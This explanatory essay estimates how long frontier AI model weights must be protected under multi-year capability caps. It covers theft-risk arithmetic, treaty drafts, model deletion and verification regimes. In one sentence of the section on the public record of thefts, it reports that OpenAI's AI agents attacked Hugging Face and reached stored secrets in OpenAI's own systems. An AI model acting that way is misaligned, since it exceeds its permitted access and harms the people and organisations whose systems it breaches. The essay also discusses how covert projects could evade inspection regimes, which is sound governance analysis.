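# How long frontier AI model weights must stay secure under a multi-year capability cap

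## Why a cap lengthens the time weights must be protected

Model weights are the numbers an AI system learns in training. Software uses them to turn a user's input into an answer, so anyone with the weights and enough computer chips can run the model. Companies with the most capable systems, called frontier models, mostly keep the weights on servers they control and sell access. Several researchers have proposed that governments agree on a capability cap, a limit on how capable AI systems may become. Governments could set the cap directly or by limiting the computing power used in training. Today rivals would overtake a stolen model within months. Under a cap, the model would stay near the top of what anyone may lawfully build, perhaps for many years, and its owner would have to protect the weights that whole time.

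### What a thief gets

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Their estimate appears in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies. The weights are the product of that spending. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on how the US government could detect and respond to AI-related threats, quotes the research organisation RAND, which says weights deserve special attention because they combine the computing power, prepared data and algorithmic refinements that went into the model. In some cases, according to RAND, a thief could use the whole model for a tiny fraction of what training cost. The thief would still need chips, and people who can get the model working outside its owner's software.

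The thief also escapes supervision. Frontier companies monitor how customers use their models and train the models to refuse dangerous requests. Bengio and colleagues point out that a thief could remove those refusals and would face none of the legal or commercial pressure that keeps a company careful. They compare the danger to that of open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, except that closed models are on average more capable.

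There is no remedy once weights are stolen, because they keep working without the owner's help, unlike a stolen password, which a company can cancel. According to the same review, when a developer releases a model deliberately, hosting sites can take it down later, but people who have already copied it keep their copies, and the developer cannot make them install a correction. A secret theft is even harder to deal with because the owner may not know that a copy exists. Even if the thief confessed and deleted a copy under supervision, nobody could prove that it was the last one.

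### What a cap is, and why none is in force

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses a simple form of cap, an upper limit on the computing power ("compute") that a developer may use to train an AI system. AI would still progress under this limit as developers found better data and algorithms. A stolen model would therefore still become outdated, but more slowly, because training runs could not keep growing. A cap on capability would stop the frontier from advancing, provided that inspectors could measure capability well enough to enforce it.

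The length of a cap is undecided. Published plans include a slowdown until 2040 and a halt with no end date. Finke reviewed earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment, and found that none sets out conditions under which the whole treaty lapses. He recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify when development can safely go further. Parties could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Under that design, the cap could end early at short notice or continue well past the fixed period, so a security planner would have to prepare for the longer case.

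Governments have not agreed to any cap on AI capability. The summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026 produced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a dialogue due to meet in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two presidents finished without a formal AI agreement. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, later said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. In Shenzhen in November, the presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's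 report of an interview with Bessent about that meeting, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions no limit on capability, and Bessent insisted in the interview that American laboratories keep their lead.

### Months in a race, years under a cap

How long a stolen model keeps its value in a race depends on how quickly everyone else catches up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest figures for open-weight models, counting the days they took to reach scores that closed models had reached earlier. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

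Other measurements of the lag differ somewhat. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmark results into one index and finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from three months in an earlier estimate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, using data on the length of tasks that models can complete. The lag is longer for hacking ability, which matters more here than most skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months.

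Public tests may also make followers look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private figure is probably closer to the true gap at the time. For the gap between countries, Finke assumes, based on an Epoch AI estimate, that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

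Seven months is a reasonable working estimate of the time a thief would gain by stealing a frontier model during a race, though three and ten months are also plausible. The race limits the damage from any one theft, but a company must stay secure beyond seven months because by then it has a newer model to guard.

A cap removes that limit. If nobody may build anything better, a model that was at the ceiling when it was stolen is still at the ceiling five years later. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that theft of weights could erase years of technological advantage. That seems too high for the present race, given the lags that Raschka and Epoch AI measure, but it would be about right under a cap.

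Long protection makes sense only if the agreement also prevents the release of models near the capability ceiling and keeps large amounts of compute from those it is meant to hold back. If a cap stopped only the leading developers, open-weight developers would be free to reach the same capability level and publish their models. At the current lag between frontier and open-weight models, anyone could download an equivalent model in less than a year, and guarding the original would be pointless after that.

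### How long outsiders need to catch up

The protection period is how long the weights must stay secure for the cap to work. It ends when the cap ends or when outsiders can build an equal model themselves, whichever comes first. Outsiders who can build such a model no longer need to steal one. "Outsiders" here means states that never signed the agreement and covert projects, which are secret AI programmes that breach it. A signatory that already has its own model at the capability ceiling gains little by stealing another.

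A negotiated text could fix the first date. The second takes a calculation. Suppose that the original training run used an amount of compute C, and that an outsider can muster only C/R, where R is the compute ratio. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for the same result by a factor g every year. After t years the requirement has fallen to C/g^t, and the outsider can meet it once g^t equals R. Taking logarithms gives

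t = ln(R) / ln(g)

or, in words, the logarithm of the compute ratio divided by the logarithm of the yearly efficiency gain.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reports that the compute language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. The study rounds this to a threefold efficiency gain each year.

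Suppose an outsider has 1/200 of the original training compute. If cost were proportional to compute, that would mean spending $2 million to copy a $400 million training run. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year (g = 3), the wait is ln(200)/ln(3), or about 4.8 years. Now suppose the agreement also restricts research on algorithms. Its drafters would have good reason to include this, since every efficiency gain lets a smaller, better hidden project reach the ceiling. If the restrictions cut the yearly gain from 3 to the square root of 3, about 1.7, progress that used to take one year takes two, and the wait doubles to about 9.6 years.

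Limits on research are meant to hold outsiders back, but they also lengthen the protection period, because a model is worth stealing for as long as outsiders cannot build it themselves. With the limits, that is 9.6 years, though the protection period ends sooner if the cap does. Under a six-year cap, it would be 4.8 years without the research limits and six years with them.

These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. The compute ratio is invented, but the wait depends on it only logarithmically, so halving the outsider's compute adds only about eight months. The rate of efficiency gain matters more. RAND's data stop in 2023, and if algorithms now improve tenfold a year, the wait shrinks from 4.8 years to 2.3. The formula also holds the outsider's compute constant. If the outsider doubled its stock of chips every year, its effective compute would grow sixfold a year, and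 the wait would be only three years.

Two other routes could shorten the wait. The first is the leak of algorithmic know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that a company can keep its weights on a few secured servers, whereas insights into training methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. The formula gives too short a time for outsiders who have to rediscover those methods, because they don't get the full efficiency gain that they would if they learned the methods from a leak. The second route is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs to copy some of its ability without access to its weights. US security agencies said in September 2026 that six AI firms based in China had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, as reported in eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model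 Distillation Attacks* (2026). If the public can query a model at the ceiling, its ability would leak in this way throughout the cap, and the protection period for its weights might end well before the formula predicts.

### What yearly risk of theft that allows

A longer period leaves less room for risk in each year. Let p be the yearly theft rate, the probability that someone steals the weights in a given year if nobody has stolen them before. The chance of getting through one year safely is 1 - p, and the chance of getting through T years is (1 - p)^T if the rate stays the same. The cumulative theft probability, that is, the chance of at least one successful theft during the period, is therefore

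1 - (1 - p)^T

Rearranging the formula gives the highest yearly rate that a chosen total allows. Choosing the total is a political judgment. The table shows two worked examples.

| Protection period | Yearly rate for a 5% total | Yearly rate for a 1% total |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 14.3% | 3.0% |
| 7 months | 8.4% | 1.7% |
| 4.8 years | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 9.6 years | 0.53% | 0.10% |
| 10 years | 0.51% | 0.10% |

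If a model matters for seven months, a company that accepts a 5% chance of having it stolen in that time can tolerate a yearly theft risk of about 8.4%. If the model matters for ten years, the yearly risk has to be about 0.5%, some sixteen times lower. A company that kept its yearly risk at 8.4% through a ten-year cap would face a 58% chance of at least one theft. The chance would be the same over ten years of racing, but each theft would then lose the company about seven months of lead, while a single theft under the cap can lose it most of a decade.

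The requirement gets stricter if several organisations hold models at the ceiling, as they probably would once slower signatories caught up. A thief can target the weakest holder and needs to succeed only once. If five holders faced equal risk, keeping the total chance of a theft over ten years to 5% would require each to keep its yearly risk to about 0.1%.

This calculation assumes that the yearly rate is constant and that each year's outcome is independent of the others. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. Attackers study a fixed target, staff turn over, and hacking tools improve, while defenders may or may not keep up. Suppose the yearly rate starts at 0.1%, a fifth of what the ten-year budget allows, and doubles every two years. The total risk over ten years is about 6%, which is over budget, and more than half of it falls in the last two years. An inspection at the start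 would have found nothing wrong. When rates change, the total risk is one minus the product of the chances of surviving each year.

The risks in different years may not be independent. An intruder who gets into a network in the second year may not copy the file until the sixth, so a quiet year may only mean that the theft is still under way. The true yearly rate is also unknown. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the defences have a hidden flaw which makes the yearly rate 5%, and otherwise no risk. The average risk in the first year is 0.5%, the same as in the simple case, and the ten-year total is 4.0%, slightly below the 4.9% that the formula gives. But if the flaw exists, the chance of theft within ten years is 40%. Money spent on looking for the flaw would do more good than the same money spread evenly over ten years of routine protection. If all five holders bought the same flawed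 equipment, they could lose their weights together.

The cumulative probability also doesn't distinguish early thefts from late ones, though an early theft does more harm. Someone who steals the weights one year into a 9.6-year period gains 8.6 years over what they could have done alone, while someone who steals them nine years in gains only about seven months. The early thief also has longer to remove the safeguards, adapt the model and use it for forbidden research.

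If the yearly chance of theft, p, is small, the expected loss over a period of T years is roughly pT²/2 years of protection. At a yearly rate of 0.5%, that is about three weeks over 4.8 years and about twelve weeks over 9.6 years. Doubling the period roughly doubles the chance of a theft but quadruples the expected loss. On this measure, the first years of a cap deserve the most protection, but companies would still be building their defences then. Bengio and colleagues report that some of the critical measures, such as securing hardware supply chains and facilities, would probably take years.

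### The public record of thefts

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. They noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems, and cited research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

No publicly confirmed theft of model weights appears to have followed by early December 2026, although related incidents have. The distillation campaigns that US agencies described in September copied models' capabilities without taking their weights. In August, an account of an attack by OpenAI's own AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, revealed that the agents had also penetrated OpenAI's systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules*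 (2026). Such secrets are typically passwords and access keys. Reaching them is not the same as taking weights, but it could precede a theft.

A record without known thefts is weak evidence that the theft rate is as low as a cap would need. Suppose, for illustration, that five companies have each held frontier weights for three years without a theft. Those fifteen company-years would still be compatible with a yearly rate as high as 18% per company, because even at that rate there would be no thefts one time in twenty. The industry would need about 600 company-years without a theft to show by the same standard that the rate was below 0.5%. These figures also assume that every theft is discovered, and a state that had secretly copied a frontier model would have little reason to let anyone find out.

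## An open-ended halt and the option of deleting models

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) believes that superhuman AI built with present methods would probably lead to human extinction. In November 2025 it published a complete cap in treaty form, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building "superintelligence", which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The halt has no end date and lets people go on using today's models, so someone would have to guard the strongest of them for as long as it lasted.

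### What the halt would freeze

The main limit is on training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or spend more than 10^23 FLOP on further training of a model that predates the agreement. Developers would need approval only for runs above 10^22 FLOP. Within 120 days, governments would have to move every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) into declared facilities open to inspectors. They would also restrict research that makes training cheaper, spreads it over many small sites or improves AI chips.

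Companies had already trained models with more compute than the limit allows. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. Nobody could lawfully train equally capable models from scratch with present methods. But if efficiency kept tripling every year, the formula in the previous section implies that a permitted run could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit, after about 4.2 years. The research restrictions are meant to prevent this. If they cut the yearly gain to 10%, matching that model would take 48 years. So if the restrictions work, the weights must stay secure for as long as the agreement lasts, because outsiders will not catch up before it ends.

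The chip rules also make theft more attractive relative to training. According to the draft's calculations, sixteen H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP, and at constant efficiency they would need 200 years to train the 10^26 FLOP model. Running a finished model takes far less computation. The sixteen chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and a model with a trillion parameters fills about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. A thief could therefore run a stolen model of that size, slowly and for a few users, on a cluster small enough to escape the inspection system.

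Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they say could take decades. Nobody knows how hard it will be to solve the alignment problem, which is the problem of making very capable systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk a good deal but might also be too short. They would rather plan a long halt that leaders can end early than a short one that leaders would have to extend.

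Several conditions have been suggested for lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers should have a record of success over years and agree that their methods work. There should be strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a single development project under global monitoring. Leaders might also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first. None of these conditions has a date. A theft of weights could delay the end of the restrictions, since it would be evidence that the controls on proliferation were weak.

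### What the draft says about existing models

No article in the draft requires anyone to delete an existing model, and none sets a security standard for weights. Companies could keep running services such as ChatGPT on monitored chips. Open-weight models would remain in use because governments could not recall them, so the draft limits further training instead.

The document mentions security elsewhere. The Coalition Technical Body, which would coordinate inspections, must "maintain robust security practices", but the document doesn't specify a security level. An appendix calls for physical protection of data centres against unauthorised access and the diversion of chips. Another appendix, which lists steps governments could take now, recommends better security for AI projects to keep them out of the hands of terrorists and rogue states. A company could comply with every article and still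 keep its weights on poorly defended servers.

The rules on withdrawal leave a similar gap. A country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and spend that time helping the others make sure it cannot train or deploy dangerous systems, in particular by giving up or disabling its large chip clusters. The draft does not say what happens to the country's model weights. The country could surrender its chips, keep the weights on a disk and run them years later on chips it had smuggled in or made itself.

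The authors omitted this because, in August 2025, they judged that using existing systems would not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so they concentrated on training. They add that once someone has trained a model that is dangerous to run, or one that can automate much of AI research, governments would also have to control its use, which would be more invasive. Their judgment becomes harder to support with each year that passes before signing, because the agreement would then leave more capable models in place.

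Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) give weights more attention in another MIRI paper, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They conclude that most of the plans they examined for halting dangerous AI work depend on limiting access to models through security and restricting open release, and warn that controlling models could become impossible if they spread. The technology for weight security gets a "medium" rating, meaning it would take significant effort to put into practice. The paper also lists two ways to make stolen weights less useful: models that run only on particular hardware, and models that nobody can retrain for new dangerous tasks. Barnett and colleagues rate both "low", meaning not even a working prototype exists, so for now a halt would have to rely on preventing theft.

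### Keeping weights in one place

Inspectors must know where all of a model's copies are before they can tell how it is being used. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose keeping weights inside the data centre where the model was trained, or in a small number of others. They rate this as moderately feasible and estimate that it would take one to five years to develop. The approach would need very good security and probably continuous monitoring.

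Those years matter because the weights could be stolen during them. Suppose the chance of theft is 5% a year until the arrangement is ready. The chance of losing the weights first is then 5% if the arrangement takes one year and 23% if it takes five. Under a five-year agreement, the cap might expire just as the arrangement became ready. Scher and Thiergart include protection against weight theft among the measures that need to start early.

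Scher and Thiergart's threat model is also more demanding than a company's usual one. A company normally expects its data centre's host government to help protect it from thieves. Under a halt, that government might want a secret copy for a covert project, and it can pressure staff or order them to give it access. Scher and Thiergart therefore say that the security must withstand insiders from the country operating the data centre, and suggest that countries collaborate on it.

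Collaboration would give more people access to the clusters. Under the November draft, verification at declared clusters could involve resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and repeat runs of declared work. Repeating a model's work requires having the model or a secure way to use it where it is. American and Chinese inspectors would have to be physically present to approve training runs above 10^22 FLOP. Staff of the technical body would get supervised access to the training data. Inspectors could not take storage devices out of the building, but they would learn its layout, its routines and the names of its staff.

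The draft would let the technical body ask for copies of any model trained in the monitored range, including the finished version. New models in that range would be well below the frontier. But the draft also counts further training of an older model as a training run, so a company that used between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP to update a frontier model from before the agreement might have to hand over a copy of one of the strongest models in existence. Thieves could then target the technical body as well as the company.

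It is also unclear who could see such copies. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the international agency keep information about declared training runs to itself unless it finds a violation. The November draft has the technical body pass everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, to the United States and China. But another article of that draft says that parties will not get access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. A negotiated text would have to exempt weights explicitly from the sharing rule.

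Giving inspectors access to the weights would reduce the risk that the theft budget allows for each person. Suppose that 100 people could each copy the weights, and that the total yearly risk from insiders must stay below 0.5%. Each person's risk can then be at most 1 in 20,000 a year. Adding fifty inspectors with the same access would lower that limit to 1 in 30,000 for employees and inspectors alike, and some of the inspectors would come from states with strong reasons to want the weights. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification risks leaking sensitive information.

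Inspection need not add to the risk, because inspectors can measure power, heat and network traffic from outside the chips without touching the model. Scher and Thiergart also discuss limiting how fast data can flow in and out of a group of chips, so that the chips can answer users in text but cannot join a large training run. This limit would also slow a thief. Copying a 1,000-gigabyte file over a link of one megabit per second takes about three months, and someone might notice in that time. The limit would not stop a person from walking out with a disk. The best protection against that might be to have inspectors from rival countries watch each other.

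### An end date that nobody knows at signing

The treaties that Finke surveyed have fixed terms and rights of withdrawal, but no criteria for ending the whole agreement. Neither the terms nor the withdrawal rights were a good guide to how long a treaty lasted. The table draws on his survey and adds a missile treaty that Scher and colleagues discuss.

| Treaty | Term when signed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
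| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least 14 years or so | Japan gave notice to end it |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years | Parties extended it indefinitely in 1995 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | Unlimited | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years | Parties extended it by five years; Russia suspended its participation before it expired |

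Someone planning security in 1968 around a 25-year treaty would have planned for too short a time. The two treaties of unlimited duration lasted 30 and 32 years.

For AI, Finke recommends a first term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. If they did agree, the restrictions would continue until someone met the conditions, and nobody can know at signing how long that would take. A company aiming for a 5% cumulative probability of theft could accept a yearly probability of about 1.0% over five years, 0.7% over seven years or 0.17% over thirty years.

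The notice period sets how soon the cap could end. Finke chose four months by imagining a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to reach the training limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest anyone has built a frontier facility is about four months, so signatories could leave in time to stay ahead. The MIRI draft would require a year's notice, and the departing country would still be threatened with sanctions or even attack if it tried to build superintelligence. Those terms would make withdrawal rarer and probably lengthen the protection period.

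With no end date, a planner can treat the end of the agreement as a second uncertain event. Let q be the chance that the agreement ends in a given year, and p the yearly theft rate. If both are small and constant, the probability that a theft comes first is roughly

p / (p + q)

An agreement with an expected life of 20 years has a 5% chance of ending each year (q). To keep the probability of theft before it ends at 5%, the annual probability of theft (p) must be about 0.26%, half of what a ten-year cap allows. A company that prepared for ten years and held p at 0.5% would face about a 9% probability of theft.

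If the halt is permanent, q is zero and the fraction equals one, whatever the value of p. Better security would only delay the theft. Scher and colleagues do not want a permanent halt, but some people do, and Finke discusses agreements with no way to relax the limits. Under such an agreement, either the weights would eventually have to become worthless or their owners would have to delete them.

### Deleting the strongest models

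In September 2026, shortly before the Trump–Xi summit, one proposal suggested that governments order the destruction of some model weights. It borrows the idea of breakout time from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. For AI, breakout time is how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted model to a gravely dangerous one, such as one that could seize control from humans or one that could help individuals kill on a large scale.

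The proposal aims for a breakout time of two to three years. Its author thinks governments need at least one year to notice a violation and respond, but that estimates of AI progress are too uncertain to aim for exactly one year. A pause designed to give a one-year breakout time might turn out to give only four months.

The argument for deleting models is that they help people build their successors. A team that starts with a better model advances faster, so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous system would take less time than the fifth before it. Even a harmless model may therefore leave too little time to detect a team using it to build a dangerous one. The author's instinct was to destroy at least the weights of OpenAI's GPT-6 and of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Governments could keep a stronger model if they allowed fewer chips, and could order further deletions if, say, someone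 published a more efficient training method.

Deleting models cannot lower the available capability below that of the best open-weight model. The proposal estimated that this model was six to eight months behind the leading closed ones, and that AI that can do all its own research was one to two years away at the current pace. Deleting every closed model above the open-weight level would then give a breakout time of very roughly 1.5 to 2.7 years. Deletion would probably have added less time by December, when Raschka's comparison had the best open-weight model only 93 days behind. The rest of the needed breakout time would have to come from limits on chips and research.

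Deleting models would help weight security because deleted weights can't be stolen. The surviving models would also need somewhat less protection. If breakout time is calculated from the best permitted model, the estimate already allows for a violator having it, so the theft of a surviving model would not make the estimate wrong. But theft would give that starting point to countries and groups that would otherwise have started much further behind, which would add to the number of potential violators to watch.

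Deleting a model removes the need to protect it only if every copy is deleted. Companies run a popular model in several data centres, some of which belong to other firms. They also keep backups, snapshots from training, compressed versions and variants for particular tasks. If there are 200 copies and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being missed, the chance that at least one survives is 18%. This assumes that everyone is trying to delete everything, but a government that wanted to cheat would need to keep only one pocket-sized drive. Inspectors who watch a company wipe its disks still cannot search every place where another disk might be.

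Deletion also fails if someone stole the weights earlier. Suppose a model was stored on company servers for a year with an 8.4% chance of theft, the yearly rate described as tolerable in a race in the previous section. On the day of deletion, there is an 8.4% chance that a thief already has a copy. Keeping the model for another 20 years at a yearly theft rate of 0.5% would raise the total chance of theft to 17%, so deletion would prevent about half the risk in this example. Deletion would also make any copy stolen earlier more valuable, because the thief would then have a better model than anyone who had obeyed the order. Defenders could no longer study the original to learn what the stolen copy could do.

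A deleted model could also be rebuilt. By the draft's figures, 100,000 H100s perform 10^24 FLOP in under three hours, so they could repeat a 10^26 training run in about twelve days. A company that kept its data, code and chips could rebuild its model within weeks if its government decided to break the agreement openly. A group without large clusters could not. Deletion therefore protects mainly against those who could get the model only by stealing it, and much less against the countries that built it. The agreement would have to control those countries' chips to stop them from rebuilding.

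### What happened to the smallpox virus

Governments have faced a similar choice over the smallpox virus. After the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, laboratories worldwide destroyed their samples or sent them to one of two authorised repositories. One is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta. The other was in Moscow until 1994, when Russia moved it to the Vector institute in Siberia. Nobody has publicly reported a theft from either. This suggests that states can reduce the number of holders and guard the remaining material for decades, at least when it fits in a few freezers and has no commercial use.

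Governments have not managed to destroy the last known stocks of smallpox virus. WHO advisers recommended doing so by the end of 1993. The date slipped to 1995, 1999 and then 2002, when member states dropped the fixed deadline so that research on vaccines and drugs could continue. Further debates, including one in May 2014, ended without a new date. Supporters of keeping the virus argued that someone might hold a secret stock and that scientists would need live samples to prepare defenses against an attack. Anyone who wanted to keep a powerful AI model could make the same argument.

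On 1 July 2014, a few weeks after that debate, staff clearing out a cold room on the campus of the National Institutes of Health in Maryland found six vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s. Tests showed that the virus in two of them could still grow. For some thirty years, the official position had been that Atlanta held the only American stock. As far as anyone knows, people had forgotten the vials rather than hidden them.

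The host-country problem appears here as well. The Soviet Union guarded one of the two repositories on the world's behalf and had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, but it still ran a programme that the convention prohibited. Finke notes that Boris Yeltsin, as president of Russia, admitted to a violation of the convention.

Even destroying every remaining sample of the virus would no longer rule out its return. Scientists published its genetic sequence in the 1990s, and in 2018 a Canadian team described how it had built the related horsepox virus from DNA ordered by post. Deleting a model would likewise leave behind the training methods and data that could be used to rebuild it. Weights are harder to eliminate than the virus in some ways, because a copy is quick to make, identical to the original and needs no freezer. But large training runs need far more equipment than a virology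 laboratory does, so inspectors are more likely to notice an attempt to rebuild a deleted model.

### The case against deletion

The most direct drawback of deletion is that people lose what the models do for them. In a race, going back to a model six months older is a modest loss that the next release makes up for. Under a cap there is no next release, so users might go without the better model for as long as the agreement lasts. Barnett and colleagues accept that restrictions would delay some benefits of AI, though they think many advantages of narrow, specialised systems would remain available. They also say that those who design a halt should preserve AI's benefits and make the halt reversible once safety is assured. Deletion is harder to reverse than a ban on training, because the owner could rebuild the model only by paying to train it again, and only if the methods, data and skilled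 people were still available.

Deletion could also make the halt harder to end. Scher and colleagues want years of successful alignment research before the restrictions are lifted, and researchers would learn most about dangerous systems from the most capable models available. If governments destroyed those models, researchers would have to test their methods on weaker ones, without being sure that the results would apply to stronger ones. A supporter of deletion can reply that safety researchers might also use strong models to speed up AI development, intentionally or not, and that a longer breakout time justifies some loss of knowledge.

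The MIRI draft encourages countries to join by letting members keep using AI chips and existing models under supervision. Deleting the best models would make that offer less attractive. The United States, as the leading country, would lose most, and it would give up its lead without knowing whether Beijing had a stolen copy. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* similarly questions whether Washington would accept any freeze if it could not confirm that Beijing was complying. Deletion is harder to confirm than a freeze on large training runs, because those runs require buildings full of chips and a great deal of electricity.

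Deletion makes most sense for a model that few people use yet, has existed only briefly and in few places, and is well ahead of any open-weight model. A company's unreleased models might qualify. Deletion makes less sense for a product that has run for a year in dozens of data centres, because an earlier theft or a forgotten copy is more likely and the public would lose more.

Governments could also take a model out of service and keep a single copy offline, guarded by people from several countries. Far fewer people and machines would have access to the weights, and researchers could still apply to use them. The parties could restore the model when the halt ended, but someone would have to guard the copy until then, as the United States and Russia have guarded the smallpox virus for more than forty years.

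## Plan A, a slowdown lasting until 2040

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, would let AI advance slowly under a ceiling that governments raise over time, whereas MIRI's halt would hold it at its present level. The plan comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting team led by Daniel Kokotajlo and best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress runs out of control within a few years. The new scenario is a recommendation, told year by year, in which the United States and China agree on a slowdown that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In Axios' *First look* (2026), co-author Thomas Larsen says he wants the transition to take perhaps a decade instead of one year.

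### Tracing the chips

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes the deal in *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and make. They would trace existing chips by checking customer records and looking for large data centres, and the authors expect them to find 98.5% of these chips. Companies would then move the chips to licensed sites that the other country's auditors could inspect. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.

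Each government would assume the other had hidden some chips. One author estimates that a competent covert Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's AI compute, and the team thinks an American project could probably do the same. In the scenario, the world has computing power equal to about 200 million H100 chips at the start of 2029, so 0.5% would be about a million.

From the early 2030s, companies would train stronger models, and both governments would raise the capability cap at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would pause at roughly the level of the most gifted humans and use those models for alignment research. The authors prefer this to a freeze because better models can do more safety research. One author guesses that the chance of a great future is 95% under a ten-year Plan A that governments carry out well, 50% under ten years of uniform compute caps, and 20% with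 no slowdown.

### Public algorithms and secret weights

AI companies now try to protect both their weights and their training methods. Plan A would keep the weights secret but publish the methods. Under "total research transparency", the authors' preferred design, anyone could immediately read almost all training code, algorithms and experimental results. The weights and some of the training data and settings would be kept in a database that no human could open, including the company's own researchers.

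A researcher at METR, which evaluates frontier models, supports making AI research public in *total research transparency would be nice*. METR has to justify each question it puts to a company, and for months only a small team at METR could discuss the answers. If the research were public, outside scientists could look for dangers that nobody had thought to ask about, and rival companies could point out violations as they happened. According to Plan A, companies would also have less reason to race for better algorithms if competitors could copy them immediately.

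Covert projects could read the research too, so the authors compare the design with two more secretive ones. In "filtered transparency", researchers and auditors work inside a guarded site. Redacted reports, finished weights and the researchers can leave. In "algorithmic security", researchers and auditors live on the site and send out almost nothing. One author's estimates for the three designs are below.

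| Design | Algorithms and data leaked | Weights defended | Total progress leaked to covert projects | Safety-relevant information available outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 90% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 99% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 99.9% | 7% | 0% |

Even the most open design leaks less than 100% of algorithms and data, because large datasets stay secret. To get the total, the author assumes that half of AI progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute. A thief who takes the weights gets the benefit of the compute. The total is then

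0.5 × (share of algorithms and data leaked) + 0.5 × (share of weights not defended)

For total research transparency, the figure is 0.5 × 67% plus 0.5 × 10%, or about 38%. Weights account for only five of those 38 percentage points, and half a point under filtered transparency. If these figures are right, it seems that better weight security would hardly matter. The team says it has no security experts and would like some to make their own forecasts.

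Publishing the algorithms may also make the deal harder to sign. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that China would be drawn to the deal by access to American research, which is also the term Washington would be least likely to accept. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. The METR researcher, though sympathetic, concedes that governments would have to force powerful companies to give up very valuable intellectual property, and that the United States would lose much of its lead.

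Other critics fear that open publication will help someone find a far more efficient way to train AI. They would restrict advanced research to people with security clearances and place Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. That would slow the spread of ideas, but if the two governments shared a very efficient method, each could use it in secret.

Plan A would reduce leaks mainly by limiting algorithmic research, so that there are fewer new algorithms to leak. Most progress would come from larger training runs, which inspectors can see. A covert project can copy a published algorithm, but it would have to steal the weights to get the results of a training run on millions of chips.

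### What "90% of weights defended" can mean

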